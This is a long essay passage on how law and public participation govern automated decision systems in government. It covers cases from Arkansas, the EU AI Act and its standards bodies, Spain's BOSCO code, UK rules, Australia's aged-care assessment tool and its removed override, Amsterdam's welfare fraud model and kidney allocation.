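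Many people lost hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses couldn't change the result, and officials defended this as fairer than relying on individual nurses' opinions.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several recipients. In early 2017 a state judge temporarily stopped the department from applying the formula to them, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order that November. The lawsuit also exposed mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy.

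In May 2018 the judge struck down the use of the formula altogether, because the department had not properly told the public that it would set people's hours this way. He also blocked an attempt to bring the formula back through an emergency rule. The department moved to a different method in 2019.

The ruling shows that rulemaking law can apply to a scoring formula, but people had already had fewer hours of care for two years, and they needed lawyers to find out why. The judge didn't decide whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs. If the department had described the formula in its notice, considered the comments and kept every group's hours the same, it would probably have won on this point. Comments could still have helped, because people who knew about cerebral palsy might have asked how the formula treated it before the software cut anyone's care.

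### Settings that come with a purchase

An agency that buys a finished system may never ask whether one of its settings counts as a rule. Its purchasing officers compare price, security and delivery dates, and the contract doesn't require public comment. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that this lets vendors make policy without the expert deliberation or public reasons that administrative law calls for. If a vendor chose to tolerate false positives and nobody at the agency considered that choice, the agency has no reasoning of its own for a court to review. They would treat the choice as arbitrary even if it turned out to be sensible.

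Jacobs and Mulligan list ways to involve the public whether an agency builds a system or buys one, such as a call for comments or rounds of expert review with public feedback. If the agency is buying, these would work best before it signs the contract, because afterwards the vendor can charge for changes.

Vendors often keep the formula secret as well. Houston's school district used scores from SAS's EVAAS software in deciding whether to dismiss teachers, but SAS treated the software as a trade secret, and even the district could not check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secret, but that if the secrecy prevented a fair procedure, the district would have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

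This deals well with trade secrecy because it lets the vendor keep its property and makes the agency responsible for what it buys. Other courts have been more tolerant. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider Eric Loomis's COMPAS score at sentencing, although the developer would not reveal how it weighted the inputs. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence.

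In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, agencies must test the system, assess its impact before use, monitor it afterwards and offer people a way to appeal. They must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies are supposed to seek public feedback where appropriate, but they don't have to publish the impact assessment or the threshold. People outside government cannot sue to enforce the memoranda.

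### What the AI Act puts on file

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does more than the American rules to make developers record their choices. Before anyone sells or uses a "high-risk" AI system, its developer must prepare a technical file stating what the system is designed to optimise for, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. For the benefits office, the file should cover the objective, the reason for relying on recorded overpayments, and probably the reason for acting at 20 per cent.

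Regulators can demand this file, but the Act gives claimants and members of parliament no right to see it. The developer keeps it for ten years, and the authorities that read it have duties of confidentiality.

Two other duties disclose less information, but to more people. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how people will supervise the software. The body must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. The developer's entry gives the system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the system is. The public can read most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and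 border control go into a restricted part.

A claimant could therefore learn from the database that the office scores people for risk of overpayment. She might also learn how accurate the developer says the model is. She might not learn the threshold, since the office may set that itself after buying the software.

When a developer makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment of whether it complies with the Act. A change counts as substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Moving the office's threshold from 60 to 20 per cent might count if nobody had foreseen it. If the developer's plan allowed any threshold between 10 and 70 per cent, the change would need no new assessment, although it would add 560 needless investigations. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics,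 the developer carries out the assessment itself.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed formula like the one in Arkansas would probably fall outside it, whatever its effect on people's care. Tax agencies also have more freedom, because the Act's preamble says that systems for their administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools.

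None of the main duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

### Private committees that write the detail

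The Act requires developers to achieve "appropriate" accuracy and to look for bias in their data, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these through a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards will cover data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and several other requirements for high-risk systems. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a developer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

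A standard can make policy without setting a threshold. If it requires developers to report overall accuracy but not false positives by group, a regulator may never learn that casual workers face most of the needless investigations.

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out whom its members represented, and that large technology companies dominated the work. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she argued that the two bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. She also cited a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the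 EU's highest court, held that such standards form part of EU law.

The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity that works by consensus. Seven of its officials advise the committee but have no vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can reject a finished standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law. The European Parliament and national governments can object only after the Commission has published the reference to the standard.

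Under this arrangement, experts check the result at the end, but the public cannot follow the debate that leads to it. Trade unions and civil society groups take part, but confidentiality requirements cover all the ongoing projects, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A union's representative can argue about how to measure bias but may not be free to show a draft to the union's members.

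The 2024 judgment gave the public access to finished standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a further letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court did not decide whether people could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken real steps to hold the committees to account and reviews the substance of each standard. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to press standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. These suggestions are not binding, and the Commission does not control how the committees run their meetings.

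### Credit scores at the Court of Justice

European data protection law gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies used to be able to avoid these rules easily. For example, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and a bank decided whether to lend, so each could say that the other had made the decision or that a human had been involved.

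The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked the German credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose staff nearly always follow a score.

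In February 2025 the Court said more about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's.

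These rulings help individuals considerably, but they do not require anyone to justify the lender's cut-off, and a credit agency may not even know what it is. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but this right also concerns individual cases.

### The code of a Spanish subsidy program

Spain offers some households a discount on electricity bills, and suppliers use a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies. BOSCO applies fixed rules and has no learned model. The transparency group Civio built its own eligibility checker and found that BOSCO rejected some people who seemed to qualify. In 2018, Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code.

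The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to hand over the code. It treated access as part of the public's right to information about how the state makes decisions, especially when software determines whether people receive social benefits. Courts must still weigh the competing interests in each case, so the ruling doesn't guarantee access to the code of every program.

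With the code, Civio could compare BOSCO line by line with the decree that sets the rules for the discount and see whether the program applied the income limits correctly. Such a check would have helped the Australian job seekers whose payments officials cancelled under an outdated system. The income limits for the Spanish discount were already public because the government had set them by decree. Anyone who wanted to know why the government chose those limits would have to look at the debates and documents behind the decree.

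### Britain's safeguards and the official who signs

British data protection law has a similar right, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards when an organisation uses personal data to make a significant decision about somebody solely by automated processing. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

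A decision counts as solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers may define that phrase further in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Parliament could therefore vote on which claimants are entitled to an explanation, but not on the threshold that affected them. Police do not have to provide the safeguards when an exemption is necessary, for example to protect an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision falls outside the rules if a human merely had an opportunity to influence it.

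At the benefits office, investigators decide what to do about each flagged file, so Article 22C probably wouldn't cover their decisions. It probably wouldn't cover decisions made with the DWP's advances model either, because an employee approves or declines each high-risk request. A claimant could argue that delaying her money until that employee reviewed her request was itself a fully automated decision. She would then have to show that the delay affected her about as seriously as a legal decision would.

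Where Article 22C does apply, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, calls for information about the particular case. A person refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, the period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The guidance also tells organisations to understand the rules behind their decisions, but it doesn't tell them to disclose or justify a threshold. It does recommend that an organisation consider whether the system itself is at fault if human reviewers keep changing challenged decisions.

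An older rule, the duty to inquire, may help with decisions in which an official takes part. It requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq (2026) applies the duty to such decisions in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. The House of Lords set it out in the 1970s, in a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A minister had ordered the newly elected council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time, with teachers threatening not to cooperate. The judges found that he had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

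Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on a program's recommendation, the official's duty should include checking that the program is suitable and reliable. An investigator who stopped somebody's payments because of a 20 per cent score would then need some reason to believe the score was calibrated. If the past findings behind the score were badly skewed, the duty might also cover the proxy.

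The duty is hard to enforce because a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks the existing test can demand more from an authority that relies more on the software. Even on the stricter view, an official could satisfy the duty by proving that the score was accurate. The duty gives a court little reason to examine the separate question of how to balance needless investigations against missed overpayments.

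The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs, warned that the public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers and that ministers seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. An official who must ask whether a program is reliable may be able to ask only the company that sold it.

### Britain's public register

Britain also has a public register of algorithmic tools. Government policy requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly, but no statute requires this. The policy only encourages police forces and local councils to take part, so it would not have required police chiefs to publish a record of their facial recognition thresholds.

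Compliance began slowly and then improved. The register held six records in spring 2024 and 59 a year later, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 it held 125, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target didn't cover the public bodies attached to those departments, and meeting it doesn't show how many tools the departments failed to identify.

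Officials publish a record only when they pilot or launch a tool. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), advises them to start filling it in during design, but they do not publish that draft. A claimant therefore cannot use the register to object to a proxy before the department has built a model on it. A department can also leave out anything that freedom of information law would exempt. The DWP withheld parts of its record of the advances model and relied on this rule in a case before the ICO.

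The guidance sensibly suggests leaving out technical details, which dishonest applicants might exploit, while still describing how the tool fits into the wider decision. Departments could go further and publish error rates.

In March 2026 officials examined how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is an odd measure of a register's success, because an accurate record of a badly chosen threshold should reduce trust.

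### The laws compared

| Law | Objective | Proxy | Threshold | Update | Who learns of it | When | How people can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | If part of a binding rule | If part of a binding rule | If part of a binding rule | If it changes the rule | Everyone | Before use | Comment, then sue |
| US federal guidance of 2025 | In outline | Partly, through checks on data | No duty to publish | Agency monitors and reassesses | Mostly the agency; the public sees an inventory | Before use; inventory yearly | Appeal in one's own case |
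| EU AI Act: technical file | Yes | Yes, as a design choice | Probably | Yes | Regulators | Before use | Only a regulator can act on the file |
| EU AI Act: impact assessment and database | Intended purpose | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Entries need updating | A regulator; the public sees summaries | Before use | Complain to a regulator |
| EU data protection law | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes by inference | No | The person affected | Usually after the decision | Challenge one's own decision |
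| Spain: access to code | By inference | By inference | If it is in the code | Only with a new request | Whoever asks | After launch, in BOSCO's case | Request, then sue for access |
| UK Article 22C | No | No | No duty to disclose | No | The person affected | After the decision | Challenge one's own decision |
| UK duty to inquire | No | If it makes the score unreliable | Hardly | If reliability changes | The parties to a case | After the decision | Judicial review |
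| UK transparency record | In outline | Sometimes | No duty to disclose | Departments revise the record | Everyone, except for withheld fields | From pilot or launch | No route of its own |

The planned British statute on police facial recognition might add a row, depending on what its code of practice requires.

### Whether code or an explanation reveals the reason

If a court ordered the benefits office to publish its code, a patient reader would find a line that sends a file to an investigator if the score is at least 0.2. She would then know the threshold, but not that managers consider a missed overpayment four times as bad as a needless investigation. If managers adjust the threshold each week to match staff numbers, it may instead be in a settings file that the court did not mention. For a learned model, she would also need the trained weights, and perhaps the data, to see how a claimant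 gets a score of 0.2.

An explanation of a single decision can narrow down where the threshold is. The office might tell a claimant that with regular earnings she would have scored 2 per cent, and that nobody would have opened her file. She can work out that the threshold is above 2 per cent and no higher than her own score of 20 per cent. She still can't tell whether the office chose it to balance two kinds of error, to suit its budget or because it was the vendor's default.

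*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people run such tests themselves, changing one fact at a time to see whether the result changes. A case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup shows how useful this can be. According to the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company's software had been rejecting women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company paid $365,000 to settle. A dishonest benefits claimant could use such a test to find out what to hide, so the office might let only an accredited adviser run it.

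Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms. People succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Being told a score without its threshold or the factors behind it helped about as little as getting no explanation.

This striking gap doesn't show that access helps claimants win. Stewart says it almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court. The coding probably widens the gap too, because borderline cases counted as having access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do this. Another 17 cases without access were still unresolved. The study also counts a case as a success if the people who brought it won, and they may win compensation without anyone reconsidering the threshold.

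Reasons for a threshold are more likely to be in a memo, the minutes of a meeting or a comparison of the options. The most useful thing an agency could publish is its error figures at the threshold it chose and at the ones it rejected. From those, anyone could work out how much weight the choice gives to each kind of error, even if no official explained it. The AI Act's technical file should already contain some of this information, and for systems that people cannot easily game, lawmakers could move it into the public database.

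A published reason may also be wrong. Outside reviewers doubted the US Justice Department's explanation of its earlier prison cut points, which they could do only because they had the figures for more than one version.

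## What happened when parliaments and the public examined these choices

Legislators can question officials about an automated decision even if no law requires the agency to publish anything. In 2026, Australian senators questioned officials about the formula that sets how much help older people get at home. By then the formula was already in use. The government had settled the formula's most disputed feature, the loss of the assessor's power to override it, while preparing a budget two years earlier.

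### How Australia's formula sets home care

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then assigns the applicant a funding class, refers them to a separate scheme for lighter needs or classifies them as ineligible. There are eight classes for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025). At launch, the budgets ranged from about A$10,700 a year in the lowest class to about A$78,100 in the highest.

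Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what a person can do unaided, and the second covers how well their needs are already met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities.

Suppose two women both need help to shower, but one has a daughter who comes every morning to help her. They would look the same in the first layer but different in the second, so the daughter's unpaid work could reduce her mother's funding. Trial data could not settle whether it should, because that depends on what families owe each other.

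A second algorithm puts each person in a priority category, from standard to urgent, which affects how long the money takes to arrive, and the delay can matter as much as the amount. SBS News reported that John Wilson's family spent A$2,000 of their own money on a ramp and a rented fall monitor. He died in late April 2026, and his funding came through three weeks later. His case doesn't prove that the algorithm misjudged him, since a shortage of money can also cause delays.

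The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. That is true of the first two layers, but the third is a learned model, consisting of regression equations that statisticians fit to data.

The public had some chance to comment on the rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), published that April, had sections on the classification levels and the meaning of compounding factors. But in October an official wrote in an email that the Rules set out only the first two layers and did not specify the equations. A reader of the Rules could therefore learn that a factor counted, but not how much.

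### How assessors lost the override

In 2023 the department tested the new assessment questions on older people for three months and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. The consultants understood that further testing would help decide how far a human decision-maker kept the final say over funding. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly determined anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

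Senators later learned at a hearing that the government had made that decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Officials also told senators that nobody had consulted the public on the final algorithm, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

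Many assessors seem to have found out only around the launch. On the eve of the launch, department officials telephoned the organisations that employ them, using a script that is among the released papers. According to the script, assessors who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the program's result. An assessor who thought that a person in class 3 belonged in class 4 could not change the result, and there was no exception for First Nations people. The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only to recommend short-term services or residential care. Officials would monitor its use as part of managing the organisations' contracts, which are worth A$1.5 billion over five years.

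The department told assessors to stop using the override and described this as clarifying the assessment manual. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had worked on the tool's design in an advisory group, called the finished system a betrayal of what the group intended. The assessors kept all their other tasks, and the formula itself may not have changed. The department had changed the rules for using the tool, a change like the one that took the release option from American immigration officers.

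### The department's case for one rule

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's main argument is consistency. In its *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that a human always carries out the assessment, and that the automated part only applies the Aged Care Rules, which have to be the same for everyone.

This argument is stronger than the minister's critics usually allow, because the money is limited. At launch, class 3 was worth about A$22,000 a year and class 4 about A$29,700. If assessors moved 200 out of every 1,000 people from class 3 to class 4, the extra cost would be A$1.54 million a year, enough to fund 70 other people in class 3. People with generous or persuadable assessors would gain, and they would not necessarily be the people with the greatest needs.

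Rae also defended the new tool by describing the problems with the system it replaced. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), some people had waited ten months for an assessment, and about A$4 billion went unspent. These problems justify a faster system, but not removing assessors' power to override the result, since the program can produce it just as quickly either way.

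Consistency is also no evidence of accuracy, because a formula can underestimate everybody's needs in the same way. The department's evidence of accuracy is the 22,002 trial assessments, together with more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. However, the depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by under 3 per cent of people in the trial, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. That explanation is reasonable, but it still leaves limited data on the people with the most complicated needs.

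According to a commentary in Aged Care Insite, there are no studies of how well the tool's assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Its less serious criticism is that errors compound across the tool's 11 validated instruments. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. This overstates the problem, because most people don't take all 11 and one wrong answer may not move anybody into another class.

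### Reviews, a Senate bill and the Ombudsman

Anyone unhappy with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to review it. The minister said about 800 people had done so by late March 2026. Aged Care Guide reported that requests had risen nearly sixfold and gave some of the outcomes. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

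Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. This figure is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to. Since reviewers have to apply the same Rules, most successful requests probably corrected an answer that somebody had entered wrongly or left out. A person whose answers were all correct, but for whom the formula worked badly, had little to gain from asking.

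The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the complaints in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the investigation covered the complaints and not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Senators questioned officials at several hearings, and a committee opened an inquiry into the whole programme. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the settings that may undermine the programme's aim of keeping people at home.

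On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let an assessor overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require clearer decision notices, and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since the launch, as Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains. Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of what it considered wrong results.

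Because this override could only raise a classification, it would correct those that were too low, which are the ones people complain about, but not those that were too high. Spending would therefore rise unless the government lowered the budgets for each class. The bill's supporters might well accept that, but they would be deciding how large the programme should be as much as who should make the final decision.

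The governing Labor party voted against the bill, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). That morning the government had offered a narrower change for "outlier" cases. Under this change, an assessment organisation that thinks the tool has failed somebody will be able to refer the case to the head of the department, as Rae explained that day in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). The government has also set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

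On 6 October, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman's report came out 20 days later. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's findings that the department had administered the system unreasonably, had not adequately explained how answers produce results, and had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. Robodebt was an earlier scheme that used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against people on benefits. One recommendation was to give people plain explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the rules and algorithms. The other concerned a body to audit automated decisions.

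The report said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the missing equations had said it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could therefore scrutinise it. Both descriptions can be right, because the calculation seems simple enough for a statistician to check, but nobody outside the department can check equations it does not publish. The Ombudsman welcomed the October publication but could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce a result.

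A year after the launch, neither the Ombudsman nor the department could give an error rate for the tool. The Ombudsman had not tested whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimated how often they were wrong. The report weakened the department's evidence, because the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The report recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against an older person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for exceptional cases, which should open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to reach Parliament in the first half of that year. The review could find the missing error rate by having experienced assessors classify a random sample of applicants without seeing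 the program's result, then following the applicants for six months to see who entered hospital or residential care.

Restoring the override would leave the formula unchanged, so that review would be just as necessary. But if assessors had to record their reasons for using it, the department would learn where the formula fails. It lost much of that information when it told assessors to accept every result.

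### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam's city government consulted benefit recipients before it used Smart Check on anyone. Smart Check was a machine-learning model meant to choose which new welfare applications investigators should look at more closely, a choice caseworkers made at the time. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the case.

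The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also took the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the whole project, but the city continued with it. The council's members doubted that a system built to look for wrongdoing would help people who need money, even with better statistics.

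Its own tests then showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although it was never given their nationality. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases for more than others. In an invented example of one common method, the records cover 100 foreign and 100 Dutch nationals, and investigators found a problem in 60 of the foreign cases and 40 of the Dutch ones. Each foreign case with a problem is counted as five-sixths of a case, and each one without as one and a quarter, which gives a weighted total of 50 with a problem and 50 without. The Dutch cases get the reverse weights and reach the same totals, so the model no longer learns that one nationality goes with more problems.

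Reweighting corrects some of the model's error if the original records differed because investigators had been harder on foreigners. If the difference was real, the new model will underestimate the risk from one group and overestimate it from the other. Some people would still prefer the new model because of the history behind the difference.

The reweighted model did better in tests, so in 2023 the city tried it on real applications. It flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. One possible explanation is that past investigations were not a representative sample of new applications, so the reweighting overcorrected when the model was used on them.

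Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for social affairs, ended the project that November, after it had cost roughly half a million euros. The city had tested the model before relying on it and stopped when the results were poor, which is more than many governments have done. But the pilot tested only how well Smart Check worked, and the Participation Council had objected to its purpose. If the model had worked, the city would probably have kept it over the council's objections. Ending the project also left the choice of whom to investigate with caseworkers, who have biases of their own.

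### Ten years of argument over kidneys

American transplant patients had more influence on the rules for donated kidneys, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). A national network sets the rules through committees of doctors, patients and donors' families, publishes its proposals, and takes public comment. Until 2014, time on the waiting list was usually the most important factor in deciding who received a kidney.

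In the mid-2000s the kidney committee began looking for a rule that would save more years of life. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, it discussed a score that estimated how many extra years each patient would gain from a transplant. Unlike the British liver score, it would have counted years beyond the first five, so it strongly favoured the young. Clive Grawe, a middle-aged man with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting what such a rule would mean for patients like him. Many others also objected, and the committee dropped the idea.

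A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients of about the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials warned that this might break age discrimination law, so the committee dropped it too. Under the final rule, which took effect in December 2014, the 20 per cent of patients likely to live longest with a transplant are the first to be offered the 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest. For the remaining kidneys, priority still depends heavily on waiting time.

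The new rule also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a hospital put the patient on the list. Black patients had often joined the list late because doctors referred them late, so the change moved many of them up. Their share of transplants rose after the rule took effect.

The public debate therefore changed the objective itself, which the Amsterdam council could not do, but it was slow. The network estimated that the final rule would add 8,380 years of life for each year's transplants. If so, about that many were lost for each year the debate delayed the rule. This comparison is not entirely fair, because without the debate the committee would probably have adopted a different rule that many older patients considered unjust.

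Ten years of discussion, including long committee debates about the weight of waiting time, left a serious fault in place. A patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time once a blood test shows that kidney function has fallen far enough. Laboratories calculated the result with a formula that was outside the committee's rules and adjusted it upwards for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier and delayed the start of their waiting time. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then made hospitals restore the lost time. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit, averaging about two years each.

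### Turning opinions into weights

The network later began to design a single score for each organ, with a weight for every aim. In 2022 it asked patients, donor families, doctors and anyone else interested to compare the aims of kidney allocation two at a time.

The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into percentages. Suppose a participant considers survival twice as important as waiting time, waiting time three times as important as a short journey for the organ, and survival four times as important as a short journey. These answers don't quite fit together, since twice three is six. The method allows for this by multiplying each aim's three ratios, including 1 for the comparison with itself, and taking the cube root:

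| Aim | Ratios to survival, waiting time and journey | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Waiting time | 1/2, 1, 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4, 1/3, 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Averaging many people's answers gives the committee an initial set of weights, which it can then simulate to see who would receive a kidney. The simulation is essential because people who say that survival matters more than waiting time may not know how a weight of 56 per cent would affect a 65-year-old patient.

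The results were advice to the committee, and participants were self-selected. A similar score has governed lung transplants since March 2023, but the committee had not finished the one for kidneys by 2025. By then the network had a more urgent problem. In February 2025, The New York Times reported that officials had skipped people on the waiting lists in nearly one in five transplants from deceased donors in 2024. They often did so to place an organ before it went to waste, and sometimes for convenience. Patients gain little from ten years of arguing for a fair order if staff may ignore it.

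### An algorithm built by the people it serves

The best-known experiment in designing a rule with the people it affects involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and take it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Choosing the nearest saves the volunteer's time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or have waited longer.

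In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked a small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to choose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in distance, poverty, size and the time since the last donation. A program used these choices to build a model of each person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then pick whichever of the two represented them better.

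When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method that gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it. A staff member then chooses from a shortlist of the highest-scoring recipients.

The voting method is a policy choice. Suppose five voters rank three possible recipients of food. Three voters rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third, while the other two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the pantry gets seven points, the shelter six and the school two. The pantry wins, although three of the five voters would rather send the food to the shelter. This result will appeal more to people who value compromise than to strict majoritarians.

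The participants also had to decide how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The people who eat the food had no votes of their own. Strikingly, outsiders were willing to leave so much power with the staff, perhaps because they thought staff knew the whole operation best.

The researchers ran the algorithm on past donations and compared its allocations with those staff had made. The algorithm spread the food more evenly, with little or no extra driving. Participants reported that the process seemed fair and that they understood algorithms better afterwards. Staff noticed inconsistencies in their own decisions. These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and people who spend hours helping to build something may be inclined to like it.

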